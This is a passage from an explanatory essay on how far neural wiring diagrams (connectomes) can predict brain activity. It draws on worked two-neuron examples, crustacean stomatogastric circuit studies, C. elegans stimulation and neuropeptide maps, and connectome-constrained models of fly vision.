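Suppose two neurons each make eight contacts onto the other, and each contact subtracts 0.1 times the sender's rate, so that *w* = 0.8. With a gain of *g* = 1, both neurons settle at the rate where r = 1 − 0.8r, which is 0.556. With *g* = 1.5, the balanced state is at 0.682 but is unstable. If one neuron has a small lead over the other, that lead changes at a rate of (*gw* − 1) times its size. This factor is −0.2 at the lower gain, so the lead fades, and +0.2 at the higher gain, so it grows.

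The difference between the two neurons' firing rates grows until one neuron is silent. The other then receives no inhibition and fires at 1.5, which leaves the silent one with an input of 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2, too little to start it again. The pair therefore has two stable states, (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and can store a bit. These two states appear once *g* passes 1.25, where *gw* = 1, even though the contacts between the neurons stay the same.

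The sign of the connections matters just as much. If the same eight contacts were excitatory instead of inhibitory, both rates would settle at 5 when *g* = 1 and grow without limit when *g* = 1.5. So the same connection matrix, with an 8 in each direction, gives four different outcomes.

Different wiring can also produce the same behaviour. Whether a pair stores a bit depends on the product *gw*, so a pair with *w* = 1.2 and *g* = 1 stores one just as the pair with *w* = 0.8 and *g* = 1.5 does, although the first pair's active neuron fires more slowly. Biologists call this degeneracy, the production of the same behaviour by different parts or different parameter values. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally for single neurons as two sets of parameters that lie far apart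 but produce activity that is equivalent by some chosen standard, such as a similar firing pattern. The two pairs above are equivalent by the standard of storing a bit, but not by the standard of how fast they fire.

Physiologists have built something close to this pair out of living cells. They took two neurons from a crustacean's stomach ganglion that don't normally connect, and had a computer inject into each one the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other would have produced. The two neurons fired alternately. Changing the strength of the artificial synapses altered the length of the cycle a lot, and so did changing a single type of current in a cell's own membrane while the synapses stayed the same.

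### One circuit, several rhythms

That ganglion, the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, is the best-known biological case for the argument. It has 26 to 30 neurons, and physiologists worked out its connections decades ago by recording from the cells. It drives two stomach movements. The pyloric rhythm, which filters food, runs all the time, and the slower gastric mill rhythm, which chews it, comes and goes. The neurons of the two "circuits" connect heavily with each other, and many switch from firing in time with one rhythm to firing in time with the other, so the wiring does not divide neatly into a circuit for each.

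Neuromodulators cause much of the switching between activity patterns. The review *Dopamine* reports that dopamine alone alters several membrane currents in the neurons of the pyloric circuit, the strength and timing of the synapses, and even the place on the axon where spikes begin. A synapse visible in the anatomy may have no effect under one mix of modulators and a strong effect under another. Modulators can also make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Marder (2012), in *Neuromodulation of Neuronal Circuits*, describes the connectome as providing only "a minimal structure", with the modulators specifying the rest.

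This is the strongest evidence for the second half of step 3. An unmeasured connection strength might be measured later, but a strength that depends on which chemicals are in the fluid has no single value to measure, only a value for each condition. This dependence isn't limited to the crab. Around dawn, cells in the vertebrate retina release dopamine, which closes some of the gap junctions there and helps shift the circuit from night vision to day vision.

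Fyon and colleagues simulated a switch of this kind for walking. Their model has four motor neurons, one for each leg of an animal, and two pairs of neurons that control them, one for galloping and one for trotting. The pair that fires in bursts sets the gait, and a simulated neuromodulator determines which pair bursts by adjusting ion channels. They made 200 versions with the same connections and synaptic strengths but up to fivefold differences in the neurons' ion channels, and all 200 switched from gallop to trot. They designed the circuit themselves rather than mapping it from an animal. The switch needed a modulator that adjusts to the state of each neuron, because a fixed dose affects neurons with different channels differently.

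### Similar rhythms from very different circuits

If unmeasured quantities can change the rhythm this much, animals might need to keep each one at an exact value. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this by simulating the pyloric circuit with every combination of values on a grid.

The simulation reduced the circuit to three model neurons: a pacemaker that bursts by itself, and two followers, LP and PY, that fire on the rebound after the pacemaker has inhibited them. It used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each behaving in isolation much as the real cells do, giving 150 possible trios. Seven inhibitory synapses join the three neurons. The four that end on LP or the pacemaker could each take one of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, the highest being enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. The three that end on PY could each take one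 of six strengths. That gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of synapses, and 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and sorting them took several months.

About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, burst in the right order, pacemaker then LP then PY. Prinz and colleagues then used recordings of 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the normal range on all 15.

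The surviving circuits varied widely. They included all 150 trios of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength on the grid. The seventh, from LP to PY, was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the survivors, and it is weak in real animals too. Some survivors had a synapse of strength zero, so different wiring could also produce the same rhythm.

The simulations also test the argument about wiring directly. Prinz and colleagues kept all seven synapses at one set of strengths, swapped only the model neurons, and got five patterns of activity: LP firing steadily while the others were silent, irregular bursts, PY skipping every other cycle, LP and PY in the wrong order, and the normal order. This result is stronger than steps 1 to 3 require, because the five circuits share the signs, strengths and speeds of their synapses as well as the connections, so even a map that included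 all of this could not distinguish them.

Synapse timing also affects the order in which neurons fire. The pacemaker inhibits each of its followers, LP and PY, through a fast synapse and a slow one. When the slow synapse onto LP is strong and the one onto PY is weak, PY recovers from inhibition first and fires before LP, reversing their usual order.

The 2.2% depends on how the grid is spaced and on which model neurons went into it, and animals do not pick their synapses at random from a grid, so it is not the chance that a circuit with this wiring works. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is the right way to find out how animals build their circuits. Their doubt is reasonable, because the simulations show that very different circuits could produce a normal rhythm, but only measurements can show that lobsters have such circuits. Some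 measurements suggest that they do. Prinz and colleagues cite recordings in which the currents of the same identified neuron differ severalfold from one animal to the next.

Later models with different equations reproduce the basic finding. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, simulated circuits all start and end their bursts in the same sequence, yet seven of their 15 parameters vary across more than 94% of the allowed range.

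In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) tested which parameters matter most in the pyloric circuit. They produced 100 models of the circuit with similar rhythms but widely different conductances, which measure how easily current passes through each type of channel or synapse. They then altered the conductances at random, by up to 100%, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, it survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because each trial altered 27 conductances inside neurons but only seven synapses. Even so, the result casts doubt on the hope that better estimates of synaptic strength will complete the map, at least for this circuit.

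### Recording a few neurons to recover the rest

Activity itself carries information about the missing numbers. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used pairs of simulated networks to develop a theory of whether a circuit's complete wiring and recordings from some of its neurons are enough to work out the activity of the rest.

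One network, the teacher, stands in for the animal. The other, the student, has the same connections but different single-neuron parameters, such as gain and bias (a constant input that sets how readily a neuron fires). Training then adjusts the student's parameters until some of its neurons reproduce the activity of the same neurons in the teacher. The test is whether the remaining neurons match too.

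The mutual-inhibition pair is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the teacher has *w* = 0.8 and a gain of 1 in both neurons, so that both rest at 0.556. In a student with the same *w* but gains of 1.2 and 1.208, neuron 1 also rests at 0.556, but neuron 2 rests at 0.671. An experimenter who knew the wiring and had recorded only the resting rate of neuron 1 could not tell the two networks apart.

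A longer recording of neuron 1 would distinguish the student from the teacher. After a small push, the slowest part of the disturbance decays at a rate of 0.2 in the teacher and about 0.04 in the student, so the student takes over five times as long to recover. The resting rate and the recovery rate together determine both gains, so a long enough recording of one neuron is sufficient to work out the other.

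This works only because the student has the right connections. If training could also change them, it could halve the strength of the inhibition from neuron 2 to neuron 1 and double the gain of neuron 2. Neuron 1's activity would then be correct while neuron 2 fired at twice its true rate, and no recording of neuron 1 would reveal the error.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same pattern in larger networks, including two with connections taken from fly connectomes, the larval circuit that drives movement and the adult heading system. Given the connectome and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but it failed without the connectome. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it contains, and not on the number of neurons. For example,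 a thousand neurons that always rise and fall together have one-dimensional activity.

The theory also identifies which neurons are most worth recording. For example, when the pair has a shared gain of 1.5, recording the active neuron gives the gain exactly, while the silence of the other neuron shows only that the gain is at least 1.25.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, the preprint on this theory, states that a connectome is often insufficient to constrain the dynamics, even for networks that perform a specific task. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar therefore accept the argument in steps 1 to 4, but they also show that a few recordings may be enough to remove the ambiguity. It is harder to say how many a real brain would require. The student has exactly the right connections, whereas even the fly maps are missing many. Activity across the whole brain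 of a freely moving animal may also be far more varied than the heading signal, in which case more recordings would be needed.

### When nearly exact connections are not enough

Yu and Huang (2024), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, turned the exercise round. Their student knows how the neurons work and has to infer the connections from the teacher's activity. Each neuron in the teacher follows

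dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the input current to neuron *i*, tanh turns current into a firing rate, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*. The strengths are random, with a typical size of *g*/√N for N neurons. This *g* scales every connection at once, and in a loop it does the same job as the gain.

In very large networks, activity dies away when *g* is below 1 and becomes chaotic above 1, so that tiny differences grow. With 200 neurons and *g* = 0.8, the student recovered the connections and predicted the activity. It also succeeded at *g* = 1.2, where a network of this size settles into a regular oscillation. At *g* = 2 it recovered the connections almost exactly, but its predictions eventually went wrong, at a different time for each neuron.

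Yu and Huang give a formula for how long a prediction lasts:

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ/√ε)

Here δ is the largest tolerable error, √ε is the error after the first step, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in the first error extends the forecast by only 2.3/λ, so better maps would extend it slowly.

This obstacle is separate from the missing physiology, because here the student has the right equation for every neuron. It applies to the exact course of activity. Yu and Huang note that the general character of the activity is much easier to identify, which would be enough for many questions about brains. It is also not known whether real brains work in the chaotic range, and a random network with no outside input cannot settle the question.

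### What a map rules out

Defenders of connectomics mostly reply that "insufficient" doesn't mean "useless", and the serious critics agree. When Bernhard Englitz made this reply to Brette, one of the critics, Brette conceded that connectomics is a great tool for neuroanatomy. He objects to stronger claims, which he finds in Seung's book and in at least one peer-reviewed article.

A more ambitious form of the reply is that every map rules out a great many models. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, measured how much the wiring alone rules out. They trained every possible wiring of three neurons (64 of them) and of four (4,096) on every yes-or-no function of its inputs (256 for three neurons and 65,536 for four). Training could set the strength and sign of each connection and the threshold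 of each neuron, and they tried each pairing of wiring and function ten times from different random starts. This is the extreme case of step 3, since the wiring fixes only which connections exist.

Most of the four-neuron wirings learned only a small number of the functions perfectly, but a few learned nearly all of them. The successful ones tended to contain short loops of two or three neurons, such as the loop in the mutual-inhibition pair. Most four-neuron networks approximated the majority of functions, giving the right answer to most inputs, so wiring rules out much less if an approximation is enough. Larger networks were more restricted, and typical ones failed even to approximate a randomly chosen function, although animals have little use for random functions.

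Similarly, when Fyon and colleagues gave each gait in the walking model one controlling neuron instead of a mutually inhibiting pair, the legs never settled into a regular gallop from any of 20 starting states.

Real connectomes have an advantage here because they are sparse. Nearly every entry in the fly's connection matrix is zero, and each zero rules out a direct influence that a modeller might otherwise have assumed. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a model of fly vision and report in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* that their approach is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected.

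Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, and few would now claim that the wiring matrix alone is enough. Defenders of connectomics dispute the claim in step 3 that the missing quantities cannot be obtained. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showed in simulation that recordings can recover some of them, and molecular labels might supply others. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that wiring without molecular data is not enough to infer how neurons behave, and proposes measuring the molecules in the same tissue as the wiring and the activity. The paper describes the alternative as training a model on a task to fit the missing values, which may need refitting when the task changes.

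The answer to step 4 depends on the circuit and the question. In Liu's models, the heading signal requires the fly's real wiring for every setting of the unmeasured quantities that Liu tried. But a result about the fly's learning centre reverses depending on what share of the active cells belongs to one subtype.

Critics who study modulation are right that a few recordings determine the quantities missing from the wiring diagram only for the state the animal was in at the time. If dopamine then changes the gains, the fitted model is wrong, even though all its connections are still correct. Fixing it would require repeating the recordings in each state, or finding out which cells release each modulator, which cells respond to it, and how they respond. Most of this information about modulators is not in the synapses.

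## Signals that travel outside the wiring in the worm

DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* that the worm's physical connections cannot predict how its nervous system works as a whole. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the relation between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. If a wiring map could predict activity in any nervous system, it should do so in this one, because biologists can identify each of the worm's 302 neurons by name in every animal and have mapped several more individuals since the 1986 diagram. Laboratory worms are also nearly identical genetically, which removes much of the variation between individuals.

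For a long time, researchers couldn't compare the wiring map with whole-brain recordings neuron by neuron, because the neurons in the recordings were hard to identify. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini published a colour code that solved this. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the comparison showed no correlation between wiring and activity, and an independent team got the same result a year later. Yemini recalled that some researchers couldn't believe the result, while others saw it as the natural difference between hardware and software.

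Those recordings, however, covered only neurons that happened to be active, and they showed only functional connectivity. Measuring effective connectivity requires stimulating the neurons.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time across most of the worm's head while a microscope recorded the others. They bred worms in which every neuron carries a light-sensitive protein that activates it, an indicator that brightens when the neuron is active, and Yemini's colour labels. Every 30 seconds, a laser spot the size of one cell switched on a neuron, usually picked at random, for up to half a second. Each recording lasted at most 40 minutes, enough for about 80 stimulations, so the study used 113 worms.

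The resulting atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. The team counted 1,310 of them, or 6%, as functionally connected, meaning that the second neuron responded reliably when the first was stimulated. That 6% is a lower bound, because many pairs passed neither the strict comparison with recordings made without stimulation nor a separate test for pairs that were reliably unconnected. The number of trials per pair ranged from 1 to 59.

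The atlas, a map of effective connectivity, partly agrees with the wiring. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to respond to each other, and responses became rarer as the shortest wired route grew longer. For the pairs that responded, that route averaged 2.1 steps. But a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse showed no effect. The same pair could also respond in one trial and not in the next, and sometimes the response changed sign.

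### How well the wiring predicted the responses

Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to predict how neurons respond to signals that can travel by any route. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, estimated its sign from the genes the neurons express, and used standard values for how quickly the cells respond. Then they injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and recorded the peak response of each of the others.

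Pairs with larger predicted responses in the simulation tended to have larger measured ones, but its predictions of how strongly each pair would respond had an R² below zero. R² compares the squared errors of a prediction with those of guessing the average every time. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. If two pairs respond with strengths of 1 and 3, and the model predicts 1 and 0, its total squared error is 9. Rescaling the predictions wouldn't reduce this error, because the 0 would stay 0. Guessing the average, 2, for both pairs gives a total squared error of only 2, so R² = 1 − 9/2 = −3.5. Strong responses where the model predicts none therefore lower R² sharply, and the atlas contained such cases.

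Perhaps the connections were right but their strengths and signs were wrong. The neuron AFD, for example, releases glutamate onto inhibitory receptors on AIY, but the connection is excitatory because AFD also releases a peptide. The team therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding any connections to the map. The fit improved but was still poor, so they looked for connections outside the map.

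### Messages without synapses

Neurons also communicate by extrasynaptic signalling, in which they release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid until they reach a cell with the right receptor. Many of these molecules are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* lack a protein that helps these vesicles release their contents, but their ordinary synapses should still work.

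Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 of these mutants. Many connections survived, but a smaller proportion of pairs responded than in normal worms. The wiring model also fitted the mutants better, though still poorly, as one would expect if the mutation had removed signals that travel outside the wiring.

The clearest case is a neuron called RID. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that stimulating it would not affect three types of sensory neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses were smaller or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of the four mapped worms.

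To find more cases like this, the team searched for pairs that responded in normal worms but were reliably unconnected in the mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the 1,310. One pair is the neurons M3L and URYVL, which have no synapse between them. M3L makes two peptides for which URYVL has receptors, and URYVL stops responding to M3L when the vesicles cannot release them. Most of the 53 pairs have a matching peptide and receptor. The true number is probably higher, because the search misses pairs that also communicate through synapses.

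These signals travelled about as fast as the others, some in under a second. In the crab's stomach circuit, modulators mostly adjust how neurons respond to their other inputs. In the worm, a peptide seems to trigger activity directly, much as a neurotransmitter does.

The team also recorded spontaneous activity in worms without the light-sensitive protein and compared how well the different maps predicted which neurons' activity would rise and fall together. Synapse counts did badly, the simulated network did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best, especially when six particular neurons drove the simulation. This ranking is weaker evidence against connectomics than it seems, because the measured responses already include every sign, strength and delay, as well as the effects of the peptides. The team also chose those six neurons for giving the best match.

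Randi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The worms were awake during the recordings, but a drug and a layer of tiny beads held them almost still. The added genes also made them sluggish. When free to move, they crawled at 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may differ too. If the model's assumptions about timing or response curves are wrong, those assumptions, rather than the wiring, explain some of the poor fit. They would not explain the responses to RID, however, or the wired pairs that failed to respond.

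### A map of neuropeptide signalling

In the same month, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) published a draft map of the links that peptides could make between neurons, in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) had already mapped the likely links for some peptides and for monoamines, the family that includes dopamine, in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*. In the new map, one neuron is linked to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a receptor for it, and the two are close enough for the peptide to get across.

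The team needed a cut-off for each part of this rule. Other researchers had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor in the laboratory, and the team kept the 92 gene pairs that reacted at low enough concentrations. It took the genes active in each neuron from a published catalogue and applied the strictest threshold. Distance was harder to settle. The team checked 23 receptors that each have a single known peptide, and found 21 of them in at least one neuron that touches no neuron making the matching peptide. This suggests that peptides travel beyond the cells touching the one that releases them, so the team's most cautious usable map lets peptides travel between any neurons whose fibres share a bundle.

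Even in this cautious version, peptides link 34% of all possible pairs of neurons, against 2.5% for synapses. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,300 pairs with a synapse also have a peptide link, but these make up only 5% of the peptide links. The peptide network is also less centralised. Both networks have a "rich club", a core of highly connected neurons that link to one another more than expected from their number of connections. The synaptic club has 11 members, and the peptide club has 156, more than half the nervous system. The two CAN neurons, which the worm needs to survive, have no chemical synapses but many peptide links.

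Signals that travel outside the wiring weaken the argument that the many zeros in a connection matrix rule out direct influences, because in the worm a zero means only that two neurons share no synapse.

But the peptide map shows only which links are possible. A neuron may express the gene for a peptide without releasing it at the right time, and a receptor may have little effect. If most of these links produced quick, visible responses, the atlas should have found reliable responses in far more than 6% of neuron pairs, even with its strict statistics. Many links may act slowly, or only when the worm is hungry or asleep.

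*Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026) combines the synaptic and peptide maps. It first scores how well the wiring connects each pair of neurons by summing the weights of all wired routes between them, where a route of L synapses has weight e^(−βL). With β set to 5.103, each extra synapse divides a route's weight by about 165. In the three-neuron circuit, A's three direct contacts onto C would add 0.018 to the score, and the 96 two-step routes only 0.0035.

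They then compared these scores with scores from scrambled wiring that kept each neuron's number of connections. About 78% of the peptide links ran between neurons whose wired score didn't stand out from the scrambled versions. A tenth ran alongside wired routes that did stand out, many of them involving motor neurons, and an eighth joined pairs with no wired route. Sunil and colleagues suggest that each group has a different job, such as regulating arousal or keeping the animal alive. They didn't record neural activity, so they inferred these jobs from what biologists already know about the neurons in each group.

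### Models that do without peptides

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) is a later study from Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, which also produced the atlas. It sorted the 188 head neurons into groups, once by their wiring and once by their measured responses. The wiring gave 20 groups and the responses gave six, with little overlap. The adjusted Rand score, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, was 0.105. The one clear match was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have almost no synapses with the rest of the nervous system. The rich clubs of the two networks shared only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm crawl backwards.

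A map of responses would differ from a map of direct contacts even if every signal crossed a synapse, because responses can travel several steps. Neurons that the experimenters tested more often also tended to have more measured links, although Dvali and colleagues found that this could not explain the hubs.

Another preprint from the laboratory, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, reports a model in which neurons can influence each other only where the connectome has a synapse. Matthew Creamer and colleagues fitted the strengths of these influences to the recordings used to make the atlas. In animals left out of the fitting, the model matched the responses to stimulation 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections beyond the connectome did not help.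 Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires."

This seems to conflict with the 2023 study, in which the team refitted the wiring and still got a poor match. Both studies used the laboratory's stimulation data, so the difference probably lies in the models. The earlier model kept fixed assumptions about how neurons behave, whereas the newer one learned its dynamics from the recordings.

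The 92% is also relative to a ceiling set by how much the worms vary. A peptide signal that appears in only some animals lowers that ceiling, so the percentage won't show that the model missed it. Creamer told The Transmitter that the variability could hide some extrasynaptic signalling, and that such signalling might be very important for any one connection.

Fitted synapse strengths can also compensate for missing links. Suppose neuron A sends a peptide to C, and the only wired route runs from A to B to C. A model without peptides can reproduce C's response by strengthening both synapses, but it will predict that killing B abolishes the response and that blocking the peptide does nothing. In the 53 pairs that Randi and colleagues found, blocking vesicle release abolished the response. A wiring-only model could therefore predict responses in normal worms well and still be wrong about how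 the signal travels.

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, applied the same general approach to a behaviour, the worm's irregular switching between crawling forwards and backwards. They simulated 15 neurons that drive these movements with the equation

τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + b Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, τ sets the overall speed, and fᵢ pushes the neuron towards either low or high activity. The *W* term describes gap junctions, which pull two neurons towards the same activity, and *b* sets their overall importance. The *A* term describes chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron's activity is above zero. The connectome supplied *W* and showed which entries of *A* are zero. Morrison and Young estimated the signs and sizes of its other entries from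 22 whole-brain recordings.

When given the recorded activity of 112 other neurons, the model switched between forward and backward states much as real worms do. The model doesn't include peptides, but any effect they had on those 112 neurons was already in the recordings, so the result doesn't show that peptides are unimportant.

### An incomplete list of connections

The synaptic map was never a complete list of the parts of the worm's brain or of the ways they affect each other, so the atlas's results don't show that the brain is more than the sum of its parts. A peptide signal travels between cells through a molecule and a receptor, both of which biologists can identify and block, so it is just as local a cause as a synapse.

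Suppose that in the two-neuron memory, an electron microscope reveals an inhibitory synapse from neuron 1 to neuron 2 but none in the other direction, and that neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 just as strongly by releasing a peptide. With *w* = 2, the wiring alone implies a single resting state, in which neuron 1 fires and neuron 2 is silent. The real pair has two resting states and stores a bit. Someone with only the wiring diagram might conclude that the circuit couldn't explain the memory. Adding the peptide's effect, −*w*·r₂, to the equation for neuron 1 gives the memory by the same calculation as before. If the peptide acts slowly, one neuron takes longer to silence the other, but the two resting states stay the same.

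The memory is emergent in Wimsatt's sense whether or not the equations include the peptide, and it was never strongly emergent. So we can't tell from the discovery of a missing link whether a property is emergent in either sense.

Worm researchers have mostly tried to add the missing links. *CeDNe* is software that combines the wiring diagram with gene expression, peptide–receptor data and recordings in a single model. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that such a programme would show how neurons work together "to yield emergent brain functions". Here, "emergent" describes functions that the programme is meant to explain from the neurons up.

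Peptides are hard to describe as connections between pairs of cells, however. A synapse joins two particular cells, but several cells may release the same peptide into the surrounding fluid, where it can reach every nearby cell with the receptor. Its effect on a receiving cell then depends on how much all the releasing cells have released, which a table with one number per pair of cells cannot record. A simulation can account for this if it includes the concentration of each peptide at each place. The table is therefore inadequate, but the brain's activity would still follow from its cells and molecules.

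### What would remain after every link was added

Even if a model included every synapse, gap junction and peptide link, someone would still have to measure their strengths and gains. Measuring links one at a time would also miss some effects. Suppose neuron C fires only when A and B are active together. Stimulating A or B alone does nothing to C, so an atlas made by stimulating one neuron at a time would show no influence of either on C. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* makes this point about such atlases, and Randi and colleagues also call for experiments that stimulate several neurons at once.

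Testing every pair of the 188 head neurons looks feasible. The 17,578 pairs would take about 220 worms, with 80 stimulations per worm and one trial per pair. Testing every combination of three would take more than 13,000 worms. C's threshold still explains the effect completely.

The worm's overall behaviour would also still have to be worked out, because no single link on the list produces the switch from crawling forwards to backing up. Morrison and Young obtained the switching by simulating the neurons together. The switching is therefore a candidate for weak emergence, though nobody has ruled out a way to predict it without simulation.

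Each link added to explain a model's failure needs evidence of its own. Otherwise, as a critic could object, reductionism would be impossible to refute, because its defenders could always say that another link must be missing. There is some evidence for the peptide links between Randi and colleagues' 53 pairs, because most of the pairs have a matching peptide and receptor, and the responses disappeared when the vesicles could not release their contents. Strong emergence would deserve more serious consideration if a model with every known link, each measured in the living animal, kept failing on new worms by more than the worms differ from one another, and years of searching turned up nothing else to add. Even then, a missing part would be hard to rule out. Nobody has yet built such a model, even for the worm's 302 neurons.

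## Where wiring has predicted neural activity

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but models built from the fly's wiring have predicted neural activity better than models built from the worm's. The fly models have been tested on an easier question, however. Randi and colleagues wanted to know how strongly each neuron in the worm's head would respond to each of the others. Most fly models simulate one job, such as detecting motion or starting to eat, and predict which neurons take part and what they respond to.

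### From synapse counts to simulated activity

Connectome-constrained models differ in detail but follow roughly the same recipe:

1. Take from the map which neurons connect and how many synapses join them.
2. Give each connection a sign. In the fly, modellers usually treat acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA, glutamate and histamine as inhibitory. They identify a neuron's transmitter from the genes it expresses, or use software that predicts it from the electron micrographs.
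3. Multiply the number of synapses by an assumed strength for a single synapse.
4. Choose an equation for how a neuron responds to its total input.
5. Fill in the numbers that the map lacks, either from earlier experiments or by training the model until it can do something the animal does.
6. Switch on some sensory neurons and compare the activity of the others with recordings from living animals.

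Lappalainen and colleagues used this equation for the voltage V of neuron *i*:

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Vᵢʳᵉˢᵗ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ) + eᵢ

where wᵢⱼ = α · σ · N

Here N is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, σ is +1 or −1, and α is the strength of one synapse. Vʳᵉˢᵗ is the voltage the neuron settles at without input, τ sets how quickly its voltage changes, and *e* is the light falling on it, which is zero for every cell except the photoreceptors.

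In the three-neuron circuit, step 5 can determine whether A activates or silences C. Suppose B is inhibitory, every resting voltage is zero, α is 0.1 and A is held at 1. With 12 synapses from A, B settles at 1.2. C receives 0.3 from A and −0.96 from B, so it settles at −0.66 and passes nothing on. If the synapses from A to B are a fifth as strong, B settles at 0.24 and C at about +0.11, so A activates C even though the map and the signs are unchanged.

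### Detecting motion

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the motion pathways of the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. The lobe consists of repeating columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye. The team combined partial maps of a few columns into one standard pattern and repeated it 721 times. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

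A network of this size in which any neuron could connect to any other would have about 2.2 billion unknown parameters. Assuming that all columns are alike reduces this to 3 million, and allowing connections only between nearby columns reduces it to 384,605. The connectome reduces it about 500-fold further, to 734, because it shows which pairs of cell types connect, and its synapse counts set the relative strengths of the connections within each pair. The remaining parameters are 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages (one cell type counts twice) and 604 values of α. The columns are only approximately alike, however. Wernet and Silies (2026), in *Imprecision in Vision*, review evidence that fly cells of the same type differ in their partners and in their relative numbers of synapses.

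The team set the 734 parameters by training the network on clips from the animated film *Sintel* until it could estimate how each part of the image was moving. A second, smaller network, the decoder, computed this estimate from the simulated activity. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not compare successive images, and the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion. The team used no recordings of neural activity in training.

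The researchers trained 50 models with the same wiring and compared the predictions with 26 published studies of living flies, focusing on the ten models that did the task best. Earlier experiments had shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or dimming light. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, are tuned to direction and that the cells feeding into them are not.

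They also reproduced the mechanism physiologists had found. One subtype, T4c, responds to bright edges moving upwards. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from just above, partly through Mi4 cells. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the area above first, so the slow inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. The connectome contains the spatial layout of these inputs, but the delay depends on quantities that had to be learned in training.

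### What the map and the task each contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues then trained more sets of models with parts of the wiring data missing. Models given only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual cells, predicted activity poorly. Models correctly predicted preferences for light or dark as long as they had the correct signs. They needed the cell-to-cell connections to predict which cells are tuned to direction, and the synapse counts as well to predict which direction each cell prefers.

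Another set of models had the full wiring but random values for the 734 parameters, and only the decoder was trained. These models still predicted light and dark preferences accurately, but predicted direction preferences poorly. So the wiring and signs are enough to predict light and dark preferences, probably because these mostly depend on how many inhibitory connections lie between the photoreceptor and the cell. Light excites a photoreceptor, which inhibits the next cell, so light reduces that cell's activity. If that cell inhibits a third, light increases the third cell's activity. Direction tuning also depends on timing, so predicting it required training the parameters.

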